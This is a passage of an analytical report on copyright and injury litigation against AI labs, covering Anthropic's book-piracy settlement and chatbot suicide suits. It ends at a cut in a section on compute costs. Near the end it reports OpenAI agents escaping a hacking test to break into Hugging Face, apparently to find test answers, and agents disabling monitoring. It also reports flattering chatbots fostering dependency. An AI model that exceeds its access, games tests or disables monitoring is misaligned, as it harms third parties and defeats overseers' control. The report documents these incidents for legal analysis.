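In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, because training served such a different purpose from the books. He ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one. But he found that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, even though the company had used some of them for training.

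Anthropic pointed out that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand, which would also have earned the authors nothing. Alsup replied that it had done neither. He left damages for the pirated copies to be decided at trial.

### From six books to half a million

At that point the three authors alone posed little financial risk to Anthropic. It had pirated six of their books, and US law allows at most $150,000 in statutory damages per work, so they could have won no more than $900,000.

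In July 2025 Judge William Alsup let the writers suing Anthropic represent other copyright owners whose books were in the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror files, which the company had downloaded years earlier. The class covered 482,460 works, excluding duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration. This raised the maximum statutory damages to $72 billion, about 80,000 times the previous maximum.

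The table shows what Anthropic would have owed at different awards per work. The last column gives the lowest chance of losing at which a company with a weight on liability of 1 would pay $1.5 billion to avoid a trial. This calculation ignores legal fees and delay.

| Award per work | When it applies | Total | Chance of losing that justifies $1.5bn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200 | Lowest award, for an infringer who reasonably believed the copying was lawful | $96m | None |
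| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362m | None |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5bn | 10% |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4bn | 2% |

The settlement is about $3,100 per work. In the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases. Anthropic therefore paid about four times what an ordinary defeat might have cost. But it had known the books were pirated, so a jury might have found the infringement wilful. If a jury had a 90% chance of awarding $750 per work and a 10% chance of awarding $30,000, the average would be $3,675. A company that cared only about average costs could reasonably have settled on those odds.

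Fear of ruin may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the damages could put Anthropic out of business. According to Mondaq, Anthropic told the courts that it faced hundreds of billions of dollars in claims, a "death knell" that would force it into an unfair settlement. Anthropic had reason to exaggerate because it was asking to appeal, but the maximum damages for the final list of books did exceed the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued the company in March.

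Anthropic settled in August, within weeks of the class ruling and about a week before it announced a $13 billion funding round. New investors would probably have disliked an unresolved claim of that size, so a growing company's need for capital may have sped up the settlement as much as fear of a verdict did.

### How $1.5 billion compares with revenue

The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* sets out four payments: $300 million in October 2025, $300 million within five working days of final approval, $450 million by 25 September 2026 and $450 million by 27 September 2027. Anthropic owes interest on the last two.

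| Date | What happened | Anthropic's revenue | $1.5bn compared with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021–2022 | Downloads | Claude not yet public | – |
| 2023 | Claude goes public | $41m booked | 37 times |
| 2024 | Authors sue | $386m booked | 3.9 times |
| July 2025 | Class ruling, a month before the settlement | $4bn run rate | 38% |
| End of 2025 | First payment already made | About $9bn run rate | 17% |
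| May 2026 | Final approval hearing | Above $47bn run rate | 3% |
| End of July 2026 | Final approval granted on 20 July | Above $65bn run rate | 2% |

Paying in instalments made the bill even easier to afford. The first $300 million equalled about 20 days of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2025 pace. The same sum was less than two days' revenue when it fell due in July 2026. By that autumn, according to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand.

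Judge Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. Owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, which leaves about $3,127 for each, according to Writer Beware. Two groups of lawyers have appealed over fees, and a class member who objected to the settlement appealed at the end of August 2026, which could delay payments to authors.

Owners of 1,802 works opted out of the settlement on time, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since sued. At $150,000 each, those works could cost Anthropic $270 million. The settlement also leaves authors free to sue over anything Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct after August 2025.

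### Was the settlement large enough to deter piracy?

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, which sued Anthropic in August 2026, allege that the company considers $1.5 billion "just the cost of doing business" and that the sum is too small to deter a company aiming for a $2 trillion valuation (complaint quoted in Fortune, 2026).

A company that weighs costs against benefits would compare the penalty with the cost of obeying the law, not with its own valuation. Suppose a lab can buy and scan a second-hand book for $20. If piracy costs $3,100 per book when it leads to a settlement, buying is cheaper whenever the chance of a settlement is above about 0.6%. Even if the lab discounts the payments to June 2021 at 10% a year, the break-even probability is only about 1%. On those figures, the settlement is a strong deterrent to piracy unless buying books would cause an expensive delay.

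The settlement gives labs much less reason to buy licences. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year AI licence worth $5,000 per book, shared between author and publisher. A lab would have paid less by pirating the book and settling than by buying that licence. After Alsup's ruling, it could lawfully buy a copy and train on it without a licence, which cost less than either.

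### What court records show about the decisions

Meta trained its Llama models on LibGen too. Thirteen authors sued over this in *Kadrey v. Meta*, and their lawyers obtained internal Meta messages. The table separates the contents of each company's documents, judges' statements about the facts, and plaintiffs' allegations.

| | Anthropic | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted documents | Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of a "legal/practice/business slog"; the company later became "not so gung ho about" pirated books "for legal reasons" | A memo said the AI team could use LibGen after an "escalation to MZ", meaning Mark Zuckerberg; an engineering director warned that licensing even one book would weaken the fair use defence |
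| Judges' accounts | Anthropic preferred to steal books to avoid the slog, and kept pirated copies it had decided not to train on | Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, then used LibGen when its efforts to license books failed |
| Plaintiffs' allegations | Anthropic treats the settlement as a business expense | Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them |

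The word "steal" was Alsup's, and only "legal/practice/business slog" came from Amodei, but the Authors Guild, which campaigns for writers, says internal emails revealed that Anthropic's leaders chose to "steal" books. It is unclear when Amodei wrote his phrase, because Alsup cited the same exhibit when describing both the 2021 downloads and Turvey's work in 2024. No jury tested either judge's account of the facts, and Anthropic denied wrongdoing when it settled.

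Amodei's phrase suggests that he disliked the time and effort of buying books lawfully. It does not show whether he thought a lawsuit was unlikely, or likely but affordable. The later message about "legal reasons" is better evidence that Anthropic gave liability some weight, because it helps explain why the company started looking for other books months before the authors sued. Anthropic says it did not train any commercially released model on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files. If so, it paid $1.5 billion over files that contributed little or nothing directly to its products.

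The Meta memo describes different precautions. Staff were to remove files clearly marked as pirated and not to disclose that Meta had used LibGen. Hiding the source would make a lawsuit less likely but would not help the authors.

Meta won the main part of its case in June 2025. Judge Vince Chhabria held that its training was fair use on the evidence before him, and left open the claim about sharing files. He also said the authors suing Meta might have won with better evidence that AI-written work was diluting the market for their books, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and Meta defeated the main claim, although both had used the same pirate library. Managers would have struggled to predict their company's liability from its conduct.

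### The music publishers

Universal, Concord and other music publishers first sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. At $150,000 per work, they could win at most about $75 million in statutory damages.

The music publishers suing Anthropic wanted to add a piracy claim after reading Alsup's class ruling, which mentioned the LibGen downloads. They said they had not known about the downloads before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). When they could not add the claim to the old case, they filed a new one in January 2026 and also named Amodei and Mann as defendants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). PPC Land puts the possible damages above $3 billion, twice the authors'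 settlement. Evidence from one case can lead to another, so a lab that estimates each lawsuit separately may overlook this risk.

On 4 November 2026, a judge dismissed claims over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

In the original case, both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial. The publishers say Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing on 21 October, the judge seemed open to the fair use defence (Law360's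 *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

### OpenAI, Germany and Britain

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A judge let its main claims proceed in April 2025, and in January 2026 he upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI thus lost the confidentiality of those records before any court had found it liable. The Times itself spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024, far more than most authors could afford without a class action.

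In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine songs brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court held that a model that can reproduce lyrics contains a copy of them, and that OpenAI, rather than the user, was responsible when ChatGPT printed them. It ordered OpenAI to stop and said the company owed damages, but did not set an amount. OpenAI could still appeal.

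A week earlier, the High Court in London took nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. It held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had already dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It won only a narrow point about trademarks.

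These rulings matter more for what a court could forbid than for the sums involved. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a lab might have to filter its model's answers, buy a licence or withdraw the model from a country. Liability for answers could also grow with the number of users, unlike statutory damages for downloading books.

### What the labs changed

Anthropic began buying books in 2024, probably more because it feared liability than because its view of authors had changed. By then writers had sued several AI companies, music publishers had sued Anthropic, and its own staff had legal doubts about using pirated books. Anthropic could also afford to buy books by then. The $124 million it raised in 2021, in its first large funding round, would not have paid for seven million books at $20 each, but by early 2024 Amazon and Google had promised it up to $6 billion.

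Fear of delay better explains why Anthropic chose second-hand books over licences. Turvey's instructions were to avoid as much of the "slog" as possible, and buying used books required no negotiation with each publisher. This saved time lawfully, and Alsup later approved it. The law firm Banner Witcoff notes that labs could keep buying whole libraries without asking copyright owners.

There is documentary evidence that Meta wanted to protect a fair use defence, but none that Anthropic did. Courts consider whether copying harms the market for a work, so paying for some licences could weaken the defence by helping to show that a market for licences exists. That worry should have eased after June 2025, when both Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for AI training licences as a harm, though neither ruling binds other judges.

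Some labs bought licences. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the Times sued, and in 2024 agreed a deal with News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals also let ChatGPT show recent news, so not all of that money was spent on avoiding lawsuits. *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators*, a Bloomberg Law commentary, argues that the settlement strengthened publishers in such negotiations. Sony and Warner Chappell say they have also licensed songs for AI use, according to Music Business Worldwide, so Anthropic would find it hard to argue that no licences were available.

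In January 2025 Anthropic agreed with the music publishers to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics. Liability is the obvious explanation, since the publishers had asked for a court order. The filters cost little and delayed nothing, so even a company in a great hurry would have accepted them.

Deletion is harder to interpret, because a company may delete pirated books to obey the law or to hide that it ever had them. Anthropic's settlement requires it to destroy its copies of the LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror books. OpenAI deleted its LibGen data in 2022, before anyone had sued over it. It first said it deleted the data because it had stopped using it, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

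### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic says in its S-1 that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) describes the company as asserting a good-faith belief in fair use while warning that it could be held liable on a new legal question.

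That wording helps Anthropic with investors and also in court, where an infringer who reasonably believed its copying was lawful faces far lower maximum statutory damages than one who infringed wilfully. The statement is therefore poor evidence of how confident managers are. It is also more convincing about training, which two federal judges have approved, than about the old downloads.

### What this suggests about growth

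Sales growth cannot explain the downloads. Anthropic had nothing to sell in 2021 and 2022, and Meta began using LibGen in the spring of 2023, after its revenue fell slightly in 2022 to about $117 billion. Both companies needed good writing to train on, had rivals with the same need, and had some hope that judges would accept fair use. The copyright record therefore fits the view that rivalry and unclear law matter more than growth, although the sample is small, covering only three labs and a selection of their messages.

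Anthropic's history gives some support to the argument that a company becomes careful once it has more to lose. It pirated books when it was poor, bought them when it had money, and settled when a verdict might have exceeded the company's value. But Meta had far more to lose and still chose to use a pirate library. It may have expected any damages to be small relative to its profits, or expected to win, as it mostly did.

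The argument that growth weakens caution is strongest for training on lyrics. Anthropic kept selling Claude while publishers sued over its training. At its October 2026 run rate, a day without sales would have cost more than $200 million, and retraining a model without the disputed songs would also take time. Growth has therefore made it much more expensive to give in before a court rules. But a slower-growing lab with two favourable rulings on AI training might also have kept selling, so Anthropic's decision to do so does not prove that it gives liability less weight.

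## What injury and safety claims have changed at AI labs

Injury suits are about what the finished models did to people, whereas copyright suits are about how labs obtained their training data. Since October 2024, bereaved families, injured users and at least eleven American states have brought injury suits, most of them against OpenAI. The companies often added protections within days or weeks of being sued, but regulators, journalists and politicians were usually pressing them at the same time.

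### What a plaintiff must prove

Someone suing for negligence has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss a court can compensate. In a strict product liability claim, the plaintiff has to prove a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, instead of carelessness.

Plaintiffs usually claim both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under each theory.

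Strict product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. Courts have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with invented characters. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Other courts have split on whether social media platforms are products.

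The law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts that see AI as socially useful will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, even if chatbots count as products. He told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing.

Causation may be the hardest part to prove, especially after a suicide, which often has several causes. A petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly American users at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group that size would have about 9,500 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A user's suicide is not by itself evidence that the chatbot contributed.

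Statistics may not help a family much even if the chatbot is dangerous. Suppose heavy use multiplies a person's risk by R. Then:

share of deaths caused by the chatbot = (R − 1) ÷ R

If R is 1.5, the chatbot caused a third of the deaths among heavy users. But a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which requires R to be above 2 if the only evidence is statistical. Every family could therefore lose, and the company would pay nothing for the deaths its chatbot caused. The plaintiffs therefore rely heavily on transcripts, which show what the chatbot told a particular person.

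Companies also dispute that they owe a duty of care. A widow is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, a defence the widow rejects, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

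In the Character.AI case, Conway considered a free speech defence but was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was protected speech. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Plaintiffs try to avoid this law by suing over the chatbot's design rather than its words.

### Character.AI and Google

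After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Other families later sued too.

| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Complaint and product change | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces new protections for minors at almost the same moment |
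| December 2024 | Complaint and product change | Two Texas families sue; within days Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Ruling | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| September 2025 | Publicity and regulation | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven chatbot companies; more families sue |
| 13 October 2025 | New law | California's governor signs safety rules for companion chatbots |
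| 29 October 2025 | Product change | Character.AI says it will ban under-18s from open-ended chats |
| 7 January 2026 | Settlement | A court filing shows that the defendants have agreed to settle |

The settlements covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the companies did not disclose the terms. Nobody outside the cases can therefore calculate what the harm cost the companies, or whether the payments were large enough to deter anyone.

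Conway's ruling made the cases riskier for the defendants, although she dismissed Garcia's claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, as Futurism reported. But a company may also settle a case it expects to win. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says defendants may have to hand over records of their design decisions and internal tests long before trial, and may settle because verdicts are so unpredictable. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) notes that social media companies facing similar claims from families were still preparing for trial that month.

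Character.AI made its mildest changes fastest, but waited a year after Garcia's complaint to ban minors from open-ended chats. By then, the FTC was investigating, California had passed a law, and two US senators had just proposed a nationwide ban on AI companions for children. The lawsuits probably contributed, since they had brought the deaths to public attention, but the timing fits a response to regulatory pressure at least as well. The company also had fairly little to lose from the ban, because by its account minors were less than a tenth of its users.

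Google's role gives some support to the argument that companies become careful when they have more to lose. According to Nolan, the founders left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had built there. They then launched one at a start-up that had almost nothing to lose. Google rehired the founders and licensed their technology after the start-up had taken the early risk, but it still became a defendant.

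### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Tufts Now quotes their claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT "with features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency".

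OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 filing, it said that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. His family's lawyer replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
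| --- | --- | --- |
| Late April 2025 | Product change | OpenAI withdraws an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering |
| 4 August 2025 | Product change | ChatGPT begins reminding users to take breaks |
| 26 August 2025 | Complaint and publicity | The Raines sue; OpenAI publishes a list of planned safeguards the same day |
| 2 September 2025 | Product change | OpenAI announces parental controls |
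| 11 September 2025 | Regulation | The FTC demands information from OpenAI and six other companies |
| 16 September 2025 | Publicity and product change | Adam's father testifies to the US Senate; OpenAI announces a system to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | Product change | Parental controls become available |
| 6 November 2025 | Complaints | Seven more plaintiffs or families sue |
| January 2026 | Product change | ChatGPT begins estimating users' ages |
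| 3 February 2026 | Ruling | A judge groups twelve cases together and pauses them |
| 13 February 2026 | Product change | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 14 October 2026 | Complaints | Four more private plaintiffs and eight states sue |

The November plaintiffs included the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, who blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Plaintiffs in four of the early cases also claim that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against encouraging suicide, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). If a court agreed, they could use the violation as evidence of negligence.

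Seven sets of plaintiffs asked for the cases to be grouped. OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines objected. Grouping spares the parties from arguing the same points twelve times, but it can slow down the family that sued first. The order stopped the parties from filing challenges to the complaints or motions about evidence until a new judge took over. That delay helps OpenAI a little, but the grouping is hard to describe as a delaying tactic because other plaintiffs supported it too.

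*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law helped file four more suits in October 2026 and expected them to join the grouped cases. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced one of that month's suits, which concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The claims have also spread beyond mental health. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's seizure medicine.

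OpenAI faces two lawsuits over deaths in Connecticut, where Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The state case concerns her death, and the federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns his. OpenAI argued that the federal case should be put on hold, but Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI therefore has to defend its conduct in two courts, which could reach different conclusions.

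Courts can also act before anyone proves liability. In April 2026 a woman who had sued the week before told a San Francisco judge that ChatGPT was feeding her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it to threaten her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

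### Did the lawsuits cause the changes?

OpenAI announced parental controls seven days after the Raines sued and released them 27 days after that. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, connected the two, saying he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done since the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). But Bonta had also been questioning OpenAI, and his office had power over the company's plan to restructure as a more ordinary business. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason that autumn to please him, whatever it thought of its chances in court.

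OpenAI had probably also begun some of this work before the suit. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) describes safeguards the company published on 26 August, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. These would have taken more than an afternoon to plan, and OpenAI may have published them early because newspapers were about to report the case.

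Bad publicity and political pressure can produce the same kind of change as an injury suit. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an investigation. Two weeks later Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers. No bereaved family had sued Meta over a chatbot, but it was already fighting thousands of suits over social media, so its lawyers would have known that similar suits over chatbots might follow.

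Age checks also had a commercial purpose. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive because of mental health concerns, and that it would relax the rules for adults once it could tell which users were adults. A system that identifies minors reduces OpenAI's liability for them and lets it offer adults a product they prefer.

GPT-4o is the best case for separating the effect of liability from that of customer demand, because many users loved it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. Six months later, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT despite fresh protests. By then the model was central to about a dozen lawsuits, so the removal is what we would expect if liability had become more important. But OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, so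 the company also had little business to lose by removing it.

None of these changes required OpenAI to postpone a new model or noticeably slowed its growth in 2025. They fit the cost-of-delay argument that a hurried company mainly resists precautions that take time, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had required an extra month of testing.

### The launch of GPT-4o

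OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual conference. The Raines and several later plaintiffs allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. If true, this is the clearest known example of a lab cutting safety precautions to launch sooner.

Part of the allegation goes back to a *Washington Post* report from July 2024, more than a year before the Raine suit. Employees told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team confirmed that the tests had been squeezed into a week. He said the team had completed them but that this was not the best way to do it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for staff.

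One of the testers has confirmed that the testing was rushed, but OpenAI has not accepted that it was inadequate, and no court has ruled on whether it was. Other plaintiffs have made related claims. Hagens Berman, the law firm behind *Lyons*, alleges that OpenAI knowingly bypassed its safety limits before releasing GPT-4o. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June 2026, says the company suppressed internal warnings (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*). These suits only weakly corroborate one another, because lawyers read each other's complaints and often rely on the same news reports.

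It is also unclear whether more time would have prevented the injuries. The tests in the *Post* report mainly covered catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the plaintiffs complain about a chatbot that flatters lonely people over hundreds of conversations. A second month of the same tests might have missed that problem. However, OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o mentioned the risk of emotional reliance and called for more study. The plaintiffs can argue that if OpenAI knew enough to write that, it should have studied the risk before the launch.

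Rivalry with Google explains the choice of the 13th better than lost sales do. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was reportedly about $3.4 billion in mid-2024, or about $65 million a week. A week's delay would have cost less than that, since customers would have gone on paying for the older models. But the delay would have let Google announce first.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, no family had yet sued an AI company over a suicide. Altman and his colleagues may have taken liability fully into account without foreseeing this kind of claim, which they could hardly overlook now.

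### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleged in a complaint filed on 16 November that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

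| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2026 | Publicity | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| 26 August 2026 | Safety change | OpenAI reports that it is isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring |
| September 2026 | Regulation | California announces an investigation and sends a subpoena on the 30th |
| 14 October 2026 | Complaints | Eight other states sue over ChatGPT and mention the attack |
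| 16 November 2026 | Complaint | California sues over the attack itself |

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before California announced its investigation, so the suit can't have caused that change, though fear of a suit might have. But OpenAI had another good reason to act, because the agents had also compromised part of its own research systems.

Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI kept developing dangerous models without the safeguards they needed, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

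Some of Bonta's evidence is about the present danger rather than what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement in early October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI received that warning in October, so it can't have ignored it in July. The 80 incidents would be better evidence of foreseeability if many of them came before the attack.

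The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as public safety. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI injured a particular person, so Bonta avoids the causation problem that makes the suicide cases so difficult. The other states avoid it in much the same way by suing over misleading safety claims. But public nuisance claims are unpredictable. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint, whereas Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million award against an opioid maker in 2021.

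Bonta is asking for penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the maximum would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million people misled by OpenAI's safety promises, the maximum would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

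The order he wants could matter more than the money. It would require OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful and remove the danger to the public. Depending on how a judge worded it, OpenAI might only have to keep the safeguards it has already announced, or it might have to stop some tests until it could show that they were secure. Stopping tests would delay its work, which is especially harmful to a lab racing its competitors.

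OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major lab had found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. If rivals do have the same problem, OpenAI may look less unusual, but it would also suggest that labs across the industry knew of the danger.

Bonta is using some of OpenAI's own published findings against it in his suit, so another lab's lawyers might advise it to publish less. But he is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly left out, which gives labs a reason to disclose more. Labs will probably learn from the outcome which approach is safer.

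### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November 2026, eight days after California sued, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their labs' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models were reportedly far more powerful than both companies' public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

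OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

If the labs hold these models back, they will give up sales when sales are worth more than ever. That would count against a simple version of the argument that growth makes labs release whatever they have. But "could" and "might" are not commitments from either company, and employees' doubts don't show what their managers will decide. The report also doesn't say that anyone was worried about lawsuits. Employees may simply fear a catastrophe, and would probably have the same doubts even if labs could not be sued.

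A lab that keeps a model private also gives up less than it seems to, because it can still use the model to write code and speed up its own research. That could help it compete with rivals without exposing customers to harm. Withholding a model avoids claims from customers, but the lab can still be liable to third parties if the model escapes. California sued over the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even though they were part of an internal test.

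## Whether the labs could pay for the harm they might cause

The view that growth makes labs careful assumes that a lab has enough to lose. Anthropic is the best test of this assumption because it has had to publish its finances. It had about $131 billion on hand before listing its shares, according to Mowshowitz. Investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

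### Three sizes of harm

US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The table uses that figure to give a sense of scale, but a court might award much more or less for a death.

| Harm | Equivalent in deaths | Compared with Anthropic's cash | Compared with its market value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1bn | about 80 | 0.8% | 0.06% |
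| $50bn | about 3,800 | 38% | 3% |
| $1tn | about 77,000 | 7.6 times | 57% |

Anthropic could easily pay $1 billion, which is less than it agreed to pay authors in 2025. It could also pay $50 billion from its cash. BP survived a bill that large after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost it about $65 billion. BP could pay this over many years because it went on selling oil.

Anthropic almost certainly could not pay for a harm of $1 trillion, even though its market value is $750 billion more than that. The harm would be nearly five times the company's cash even if it had received all of the roughly $81 billion raised in its listing, some of which went to existing shareholders who sold.

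### Why market value is a poor guide

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and the price depends on profits that investors expect over many years. A disaster that cost $1 trillion would probably destroy much of that expected profit, because customers would leave and governments might ban the company's models. Roughly:

money available to pay claims = cash + (1 − d) × value of the business

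Here d is the share of the business's value that the disaster destroys. Subtracting the $131 billion of cash from the market value leaves about $1.62 trillion for the business. If d is 50%, about $940 billion remains, including the cash, which is slightly less than the harm. If d is 90%, only $293 billion remains, or 29 cents for each dollar of harm.

Even that money would be hard to collect. Anthropic would have to sell new shares or borrow against its future profits at a time when few investors would want to buy or lend. Victims might have to accept shares as payment. The Californian power company PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 because of wildfire claims, and it agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with victims, about half of it in its own stock.

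### The bills for computing power

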